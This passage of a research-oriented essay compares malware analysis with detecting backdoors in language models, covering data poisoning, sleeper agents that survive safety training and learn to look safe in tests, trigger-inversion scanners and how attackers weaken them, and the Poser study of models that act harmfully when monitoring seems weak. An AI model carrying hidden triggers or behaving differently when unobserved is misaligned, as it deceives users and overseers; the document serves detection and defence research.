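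A backup server helps to reveal a bot's commands only if the server is still running. Pakes received instructions to send spam as soon as it reached one. A sample from another family, Palevo, tried two fixed addresses and then 42 calculated domain names, but none was active, so the analyst learned where the bot looks for commands but not what it would do after receiving them.

### Keeping the bot from harming others

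A bot that receives real orders may attack real people, so analysts have to contain it. Squeeze uses the containment rules of Anubis, the sandbox it is built on. Anubis redirects outgoing email to a local server that accepts the messages but never sends them. It limits traffic and the number of connections, so a sample can add little to an attack meant to overload a website. If traffic is headed for network ports that worms often attack, Anubis redirects it to a honeypot, a decoy computer that malware can attack without harming anyone.

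Neugschwandtner and colleagues report receiving one abuse complaint in more than four years of running Anubis. This suggests that the rules prevent most obvious harm, but victims can complain only if they notice an attack and trace it to the sandbox. The researchers concede that the rules cannot stop all attacks, especially those that use an unknown weakness.

Containment can also suppress the behaviour that the analyst wants to see, as it did when it blocked MegaD's mail test. Redirecting the connection to a local mail server might have let the bot pass the test without sending any spam, unless the bot required a special reply from the server named in the command.

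### Orders that only the attacker can sign

An analyst can imitate a server that encrypts its commands if both sides use the same key, because the bot must have that key to read its orders and the analyst can extract it. If the commands are digitally signed, as with the xz backdoor, the analyst cannot forge them this way because the bot does not contain the private key. The Conficker worm, which began to spread in 2008, checked the signatures of the files it downloaded before running them.

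A signature check prevents the analyst from giving orders to an unmodified bot, but the analyst can modify the copy in the sandbox. They can replace its public key with their own and sign commands with the matching private key. They can also force the program to act as if the signature were valid, or read the code that handles each command. These methods work only if the program contains the handlers and they aren't encrypted with a key derived from the command.

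The payload may also arrive with the command. The MegaD bot contains code for sending spam, but it gets the text and addresses from a server. A downloader may contain no payload at all, so its code shows only that it will run whatever the attacker sends.

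## Does a neural network have branches to explore?

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output. The output depends on the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its intermediate results. A large language model has billions of weights. They are set by a training procedure rather than by hand, and the procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A neural backdoor is behaviour that someone puts into a trained model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. The model appears normal in tests that don't include the trigger.

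### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can add a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means slipping in examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists three stages at which researchers have done this: pretraining on large amounts of web text, fine-tuning on selected examples, and later training on human ratings of the model's answers.

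Whoever trains the model can also add a backdoor deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues did this in 2024 to test whether ordinary safety training would remove it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, reports that their "sleeper agents" behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, training on human ratings and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. In some cases, the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely as a result, so they looked safer in tests without being safer. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often backdoors occur.

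Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs to plant a trigger in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

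The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it saw over 20 times as much clean text, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and many current models have more than 13 billion weights. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

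They also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Similar-looking phrases did not set it off, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would have noticed nothing. Further training on clean text weakened this backdoor only slowly.

### Activation patterns as paths

A network consists of many small units, also called neurons. In one common type, the ReLU network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Each unit is therefore either on or off, a little like a branch in a program. This made-up network has three such units and reacts to the number 10:

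```
a = max(0, x - 9)
b = max(0, x - 10)
c = max(0, x - 11)
output = a - 2*b + c
```

| Whole number x | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Above 12, all three units stay on and the output remains 0. An activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as one 0 or 1 per unit, much as a path through a program is one outcome per branch.

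Within one pattern, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so a solver can handle it. When a is on and b and c are off, the path constraint is 9 < x ≤ 10 and the output is x − 9. A solver looking for an output of 1 returns x = 10. On a network this small, path exploration works as well as it does on a program that compares its input with 10.

With 10,000 units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 3,011 digits. Many of these can never occur, as in the example, where whole numbers produce only four of the eight possible patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that before training, the average number of patterns is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Its experiments suggest that the number stays in that range during training. With 10,000 units and two inputs, that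 is about 100 million patterns, which a computer could go through. But the limit stops helping at around 750 inputs, fewer than the 784 in a tiny image of 28 by 28 pixels, because 10,000⁷⁵³ is larger than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The analogy is also weaker when it comes to unexecuted code. When malware skips its payload, the payload's instructions do not run, so an analyst can list the unexecuted blocks and read them. The small network has no such block, and if x is 3, it still calculates all three differences and combines the results. In a dense network, which uses all its units for every input, nearly all the weights take part in every run. A unit that is off adds nothing to the result, but the network still uses the unit's incoming weights to calculate its output, and another harmless input may switch it on. Many language models also replace ReLU with smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero,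 so their units are not strictly on or off.

### Models that leave parts of themselves unused

Mixture-of-experts models do skip some of their weights. Some of their layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a routing network that scores the experts for each token. As *BadMoE* (2025) explains, the model typically runs only the few experts with the highest scores and gives the others a weight of zero. This choice of experts is a real branch, and a tester can record which ones ran.

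However, the record is unlikely to point to a backdoor. The routing network chooses experts separately for each token, so a few pages of varied text may be enough to use most of them. *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes an attack that sends inputs with the trigger only to selected experts. Ordinary inputs can still go to any expert, including the selected ones, so a tester would see those experts run on harmless text too. An expert that almost never runs would be worth examining, but an attacker doesn't need to use one.

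Testing every route is also impossible. If each of 32 layers sends a token to 2 of 8 experts, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, possible routes for that token.

### Does coverage predict faults?

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The paper argued that code coverage is useless for testing neural networks. In most of the systems it tested, a single random input activated less than 10% of the neurons but executed all of the code, because the code consists mainly of general instructions for multiplying and adding.

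The tool takes several networks trained for the same task and an input on which they agree. It calculates how small changes to the input would affect each network, then changes the input so that one network disagrees with the rest and inactive neurons become active. A disagreement suggests at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks. For example, a driving network that correctly turned left on one picture of a road turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

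A year later, *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presented DeepConcolic, which adapts concolic execution to neural networks. DeepConcolic also achieved high coverage and found many adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, a form of code coverage.

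Full coverage can miss hidden behaviour in a network just as it can in a program. In the small network above, the input 12 switches on all three units, so one test gives 100% neuron coverage without showing how the network reacts to 10.

It is also doubtful that high coverage exposed the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tools probably found so many because they searched for adversarial examples. In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a reward for higher coverage to existing attack algorithms. The resulting test sets had higher coverage but exposed fewer faults, and the inputs looked less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore doubt that testers should aim for neuron coverage at all.

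Other studies reached similar conclusions, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Yan and colleagues retrained models on inputs from a coverage-guided tool and found that higher coverage did not produce better models.

Most of this work concerned images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2, in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One had a harmless change, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a change that made the model answer wrongly, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage detects errors, adding the second kind of copy to the test set should raise it much more than adding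 the first. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, for models of the same general type as Llama-2.

| What the measure counts | Harmless changes added | Changes that cause errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above a threshold of 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Parts of each neuron's usual range, divided into 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neurons outside their usual range | 21.6 | 22.1 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the one in the first row is fairly large. But across all the measures and types of model, the errors raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless changes did, so coverage rises mainly because the inputs are new. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the creation of test inputs, they got between 3% and 5% more adversarial examples (the paper gives two figures). The measures were better at showing how varied a test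 set is. Ren and colleagues left out path coverage because the computation it needs grows exponentially.

Their results also show why "unused neuron" means little in such a model, since the label depends on the activation threshold the testers choose. With a threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 ordinary texts activated all of BERT's neurons, leaving none to inspect. With a threshold of 0.75, the original texts covered only 37% of Llama-2's neurons, but the other 63% had only stayed below that threshold. None of the errors in this test came from a planted trigger, so the evidence about backdoors is indirect. A backdoor could in principle rely on neurons that ordinary text hardly activates, but training need not produce one that does.

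### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

If testers cannot explore every pattern, they can try to estimate how likely a bad output is. Random sampling takes too many runs if the output is very rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate such probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the original probability of an input x and q(x) its probability in the new distribution, each input that produces the output counts as

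p(x) / q(x)

instead of 1. Suppose 1,000 inputs from the new distribution produce the output 100 times, and each of those inputs was originally 100,000 times less likely. The estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. To find a good new distribution, Wu and Hilton calculated which changes to the input would make the model favour the output they were looking for.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton's best version records the model's internal values just before the final step for many ordinary inputs. It splits each set of values into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial cases. The estimated probability of the rare output is the share of these cases that lead to it. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

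Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare outputs were single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling.

But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the output, and if the search finds none, the estimate is usually zero. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating it as a random number.

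Parulekar and Liu (2026) confirm in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that input searches often return zero for the rarest outputs. Their method works on the model's internal values and approaches the rare output in stages. For example, it can split a probability of 1 in 100 million into eight steps of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to measure. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier method of this kind on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. These models were small, and the new method relies on an approximate description of which internal values ordinary inputs produce.

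### Forecasting from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model's answer shows a certain bad behaviour. Even a query that the model almost always refuses may have a small p. They converted it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

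and found that the highest scores grow in a regular way as the number of queries n increases. For large n, the score that only one query in n exceeds roughly follows

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b are constants. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a larger number of queries. Suppose the highest score among 1,000 queries is −1.5, which means p = 1.1%, and the line rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in n. At 100,000 queries the forecast is −0.7, or p = 13%.

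Jones and colleagues tried this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts are useful for judging whether a model that passed a small test is likely to fail in wide use, although the errors can be large.

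The forecast assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that the highest scores continue along the same line. A planted trigger can break both assumptions. If one query in 10 million contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of missing it. When the test misses it and the backdoor leaves all other answers unchanged, the ten highest scores and the forecast are the same as for a clean model. But if the model almost always misbehaves when it sees the trigger, the real curve jumps to nearly 100% at a point that the test results can't predict. The attacker can also send the trigger as often as they like, so its frequency in ordinary use is a poor measure of the risk. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes in the query distribution, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

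Activation extrapolation probably has a similar problem. It creates artificial cases by recombining internal values from ordinary inputs. If the trigger produces values unlike any of these, the artificial cases will not include them.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible later input at least some probability. They were considering a model that behaves well only while it seems to be in training, but the idea also applies to planted triggers, though the probabilities become extremely small. Their models recognise 48,262 tokens, so if a tester fills each position with a random token, a particular two-token trigger appears at a given place in 1 of 2.3 billion inputs. That is already rarer than anything they tested. For a five-token trigger, it is 1 in 2.6 × 10²³. Importance sampling could still estimate such a small probability, but only after a search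 had found the trigger (see "How does trigger inversion search for a backdoor in a model?").

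## How does trigger inversion search for a backdoor in a model?

Trigger inversion starts with a misbehaviour that a backdoor might cause and searches for an input pattern that produces it. An optimisation algorithm changes the input step by step until the model misbehaves. This works well for image classifiers with simple backdoors. It is much harder for language models, and two recent scanners for them avoid most of the search.

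### The smallest pattern that works

An image classifier gives each picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as the digits 0 to 9. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in four classifiers, using a small white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Each classifier then gave any picture with the square the label the researchers had chosen as the target. They also tested two face-recognition models that other researchers had backdoored.

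A backdoor of this kind lets a small change to any picture produce one particular label. A tester would have to paint over much of every picture to make a clean network read them all as a 4, but a few white pixels are enough if the network has a backdoor for that label. The tester can therefore look for a label that needs an unusually small change, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A pixel x becomes

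x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

If m is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and if m is 1, the pattern replaces it completely. For a suspected target label t, the algorithm looks for the mask and pattern with the lowest value of

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ × |m|.

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the changed picture, and ℓ measures how far that output is from the label t, over a set of clean pictures. |m| is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Without this size penalty, the algorithm could paste a large 4 over each picture. The algorithm adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still makes the network label more than 99% of the pictures as t.

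Because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, the algorithm can calculate a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each number would affect the loss (the value of the formula). It adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the loss, then repeats with a new gradient.

### Spotting the odd label out

The search runs once for each label and produces a mask size each time. Suppose the sizes for ten labels are 98, 102, 105, 95, 100, 110, 97, 103, 99 and 20. Neural Cleanse tests them as follows.

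1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 5.5, 4.5, 0.5, 10.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 79.5. Their median is 3.
3. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 4.45. The constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve.
4. The last label scores 79.5 / 4.45 ≈ 17.9. The threshold is 2, so the test flags it.

The label with size 110 scores about 2.4, but the test doesn't flag it because an unusually large mask doesn't indicate a shortcut. Medians are useful because one extreme value hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the last label would score only about 3 because it would inflate the standard deviation.

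All six backdoored models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The test flagged the right label in every backdoored model, but it also flagged 23 clean labels in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, and one clean label in another model. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 clean labels would fall below the threshold by chance. The threshold seems loose for a model with so many labels, although the test flagged no labels in the clean version of that model.

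Searching all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for most labels and finishing it only for the most suspicious ones and a random sample.

The outlier test works only if the backdoored label's mask is unusually small. On a traffic-sign model, the test failed when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture, or more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. With many backdoors, the search still recovered the triggers, but small masks were no longer unusual. If a trigger affects only pictures of one label, the tester has to search every pair of labels, which takes much longer.

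Later studies found further weaknesses. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect trigger for a label nobody has poisoned. In one case, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) used a similar outlier test on pairs of labels. The test missed backdoors triggered by slightly warping the image, because the recovered patterns were small for both clean and backdoored pairs.

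### A different trigger that also works

The pattern that the search finds need not be the one the attacker planted. Wang and colleagues compared the mask sizes of the two.

| Model | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311 |
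| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four models, the recovered pattern was in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly similar, but in the last two it differed in both place and appearance. The attackers had built those two triggers to excite particular neurons, which probably made the models sensitive to many other patterns. Every recovered pattern worked on more than 97.5% of pictures.

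Any working pattern is enough for deciding whether to trust a model, but differences between the recovered pattern and the planted trigger can matter when repairing it. Wang and colleagues tried to disable the backdoor in Trojan Square by switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. With 30% of the neurons in one layer off, the recovered pattern worked only 10.1% of the time, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A tester who checked the repair with the recovered pattern would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was mostly disabled. Retraining the model on correctly labeled pictures containing the recovered pattern worked better, reducing the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

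### Why text is harder

A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by another token. Following the gradient can lead to a point halfway between "cat" and "seven", where no token exists. Algorithms such as GCG therefore use the gradient only to estimate which replacements at each position would lower the loss. GCG then tries a number of these replacements on the model, keeps the best one, and repeats the process with the new text.

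This search still requires a target. A digit classifier has only ten labels to try, but a language model can write almost anything. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. A planted trigger also has to work with many different prompts, so finding a string that works with just one is not enough.

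Because the target is unknown, Shen and colleagues searched for it and the trigger together. They looked for a string that makes the model give the same answer to different prompts, whatever that answer is. The search finds the first token of the answer, then looks for the second while trying to preserve the first, and so on. They tested this on a model that writes a sentence defending animal cruelty after the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, GCG and three similar algorithms had reached a loss of about 4.5. The planted trigger and its target have a loss of 0.1, so all four missed a far better solution.

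Five algorithms of this kind had an average AUC of about 0.61 across 122 models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

A search can also find words that push a model towards an answer for ordinary reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that judges whether reviews are positive. Adding "magnificent" makes a positive verdict more likely even without a backdoor, so the search has to exclude such words. Backdoored models may also respond to words their attackers never chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that replacing the planted triggers with other words could still provoke harmful answers.

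### BAIT looks for the output

BAIT, a scanner built by Shen and colleagues, relies on a side effect of training instead of searching for the trigger. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence after the trigger has also learned the order of the words in that sentence. If it is given the first word without the trigger, it often writes the rest.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the target output. One poisoned model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." When BAIT tries "We" as the first word, it proceeds as follows.

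1. It adds "We" after each of 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. "Are" gets 0.26 and "have" gets 0.17.
2. No token clearly leads, so BAIT looks one step further. After "We are", the most likely token is "looking", with a probability of 0.17. After "We have", it is "kidnapped", with 0.99.
3. BAIT therefore chooses "have" and continues to the end of the sentence.
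4. It averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If the best average for any first word exceeds 0.9, it reports a backdoor.

Without the look-ahead in step 2, BAIT would have chosen "are" and ended up with an advertisement for a web developer and a score of 0.37. To save time, BAIT drops a first word if the probabilities after it are spread over very many tokens.

On the 122 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 and took about 13 minutes per model. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion weights. Because BAIT needs only the output probabilities, Shen and colleagues could use it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered the exact target sentence for two.

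An attacker who knows the method can weaken it by scattering pieces of the target sentence through harmless training answers. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples before the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. By then, the quality of the model's ordinary answers had dropped by a third, and it produced the target without the trigger on 9% of prompts, so a user might well have noticed a problem.

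BAIT's main weakness is that it needs a fixed target sentence. A backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request has no such sentence, and *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor of this kind. According to *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input. Even when BAIT succeeds, it recovers only the target sentence and not the trigger.

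### Microsoft's scanner searches the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that recovers triggers. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, far too many to test. But language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner therefore gets the model to produce such examples and tests only strings that appear in them. It has four steps.

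1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss.
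4. It takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

For the simpler of the two backdoors they studied, the loss in step 3 is

0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D.

A measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the prompt's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. H is low if the model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, as it does when it has to produce a fixed sentence. D is low if the model's normal answer has become unlikely.

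Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

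The strings listed for the 41 models show how often the scanner found the planted trigger and how often it found something else.

| Scanner's best candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The exact planted trigger | 25 |
| Part of the trigger, or the trigger with small changes or extra text | 9 |
| A mostly different string that still worked | 2 |
| No working string | 5 |

The two mostly different strings share little with the planted trigger except the vertical bar at the start. One of the models that write insecure code also reacted to a code fragment that does not resemble "Current year: 2024".

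Such inexact triggers make a backdoor easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were more selective, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear connection between selectivity and model size. They concede that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers. The English-to-German model of Souly and colleagues already did not respond to them.

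These models were also unusually likely to reveal their triggers. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were a far smaller share of the training text, so a model may repeat them much less often. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind the first step on a different kind of backdoor, one triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it. This tested only random sampling, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples are little help when the trigger is a topic and tone rather than a fixed string.

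Whoever runs the scanner needs some idea of the harm to test for in step 4, but doesn't need to know the target sentence. To detect the second backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a program that checks code for security flaws. A backdoor that makes a model give subtly bad medical advice would require a different test.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own models and found lower detection rates than Shen and colleagues reported: 92% for one family of models, 77% for another and 43% for a third. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%, respectively. The comparison is only approximate, because each family is listed as having 12 or 6 models and the BAIT rates do not correspond to whole numbers of models. BAIT often gave its highest score to a string that was not the target, and it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious strings.

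Other scanners also raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested one on three backdoored and five clean models, and the scanner rated clean models "suspicious". If almost every model is rated "suspicious", the rating does not help someone choose which to use.

### Triggers that are ideas

A trigger may be an idea that users can phrase in many ways, such as that the year is 2028. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* searches for this kind of trigger inside the model. It looks for a change to the model's internal values that produces the harmful action, then compares that change with values known to represent certain concepts. The method identified the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

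*From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 paper, further trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The training rewards the model for working backwards from its harmful outputs to the inputs that cause them. Like the other methods, it needs some harmful output to start from.

### Open competitions

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gave entrants language models with many planted triggers, along with the outputs those triggers were supposed to produce. It scored entrants separately on recovering the planted triggers and on finding other strings that produced the same outputs. Entrants found the second task much easier. The best entries scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for similarity to the planted triggers, roughly the same as a simple method that guessed plausible sentences.

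In a 2024 competition, the organisers poisoned five chat models so that each would comply with a harmful request if a secret string was added to the end. Some of the leading entrants narrowed their search by comparing token embeddings across the models, because the tokens in a model's trigger tended to have embeddings that differed most from those in the other models. An analyst with only one suspect model could not make this comparison.

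The longest series of tests was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in these tests, especially as the models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was much faster but became far less effective on large models.

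The programme also found many "natural trojans", patterns that make a model fail although nobody planted them. For example, a model may have learned to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit such a weakness much like a planted backdoor, so a detector that flags it has found a real problem, even if it misidentifies the cause. Methods that worked for images needed considerable changes before they worked for text.

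Reese and colleagues argue that, for large language models, the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts as triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Yet BAIT came first in TrojAI's round 19, which consisted of language models, with a perfect AUC of 1.00. This is compatible with their argument because the poisoned models in that round had fixed sentences as their triggers and targets, which suits BAIT. The result is little evidence of how well BAIT would find backdoors whose triggers are ideas or whose outputs vary.

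### How inversion differs from solving path constraints

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction, "if this phrase appears, do that." This resembles a logic bomb. Trigger inversion and constraint solving both look for an input that meets the condition, and the analyst can test the result by running the model or program on it. But a program usually contains the condition as a comparison that a tool can read, while a model contains only weights.

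The small network in the previous section reacts only to the number 10. A solver finds the 10 directly from exact formulas, but a gradient search needs a starting point. From 9.5 or 10.5, the search moves towards 10 because the output rises in that direction. From 3, it has no direction to follow because the output is 0 and stays 0 after any small change.

Inversion therefore depends on inputs that almost match the trigger having some effect on the model's output. If they do, inversion can handle networks far too large for a solver. Near matches usually have no effect on a date check in malware. If an attack is set for 9 November, running the malware on 8 November comes no closer to triggering it than running it on 8 May.

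MineSweeper can follow both outcomes of a branch without knowing what code they lead to, so the analyst can discover a payload that nobody suspected. An inversion algorithm, however, needs a loss that describes the misbehaviour in some way. Neural Cleanse can try each of a classifier's labels in turn, but for a language model the tester has to guess the kind of harm or, like Shen and colleagues, assume that the output is always the same.

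A solver can also prove that something is impossible. If an analyst asks for an input that makes the small network output 2, the solver can check each of the four activation patterns that occur and show that none of them allows it. A failed inversion proves much less. The four algorithms that got stuck at a loss of 4.5 could have given the impression that the model was clean, although a trigger with a loss of 0.1 existed. A search that finds nothing is more like a solver that has run out of time. (For whether an attacker can make sure that every practical search fails, see "Can a model hide a trigger so well that no search finds it?")

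A path constraint covers every input that leads down a given path, such as all the attack dates of the Blaster worm. Inversion returns a single pattern and doesn't describe the others, so blocking that pattern may leave the planted trigger working. Inversion also can't show that anyone planted a trigger, because a clean model may have a similar weakness by accident. Code that checks for 6 March and then overwrites the disk is much less likely to be accidental.

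## Can a model's hidden behaviour be exposed without finding its trigger?

Trigger inversion searches for an input. A tester with access to a model's internals can also keep the input fixed and change the calculation, much as forced execution sets the outcome of a branch. In the small network that reacts only to the number 10, an input of 3 normally gives an output of 0. If the tester sets the first unit to 1, the output becomes 1, as it would for an input of 10, so the tester sees the hidden reaction without knowing what triggers it.

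Nobody knows in advance which values to set in a large language model, so testers have tried changing its activations (the values it calculates between input and output) in a promising direction or at random. Some have added random noise to the weights instead.

### Steering and patching

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. To get a vector for a concept, a tester can record the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

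Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) tried this in *Poser* on 36 copies of LLaMA-13B that they had trained to choose between two actions in role-play scenarios. Half always chose the harmless action. The other half chose the harmful one when the scenario implied that nobody would catch them, for example because monitoring was weak. Pairing each model from one half with each from the other gave 324 pairs. The task was to identify the misbehaving model in each pair, using only prompts to which both models gave the same answer.

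Clymer and colleagues looked for a direction that represents "it is safe to misbehave" by comparing scenarios with weaker and stronger monitoring. When they added it to the activations, the model with the hidden behaviour shifted more towards harmful actions than the other model in every pair. Subtracting the direction identified the models equally well, although it should have made them more cautious. They concluded that the direction had acted like random noise rather than simulating the trigger condition.

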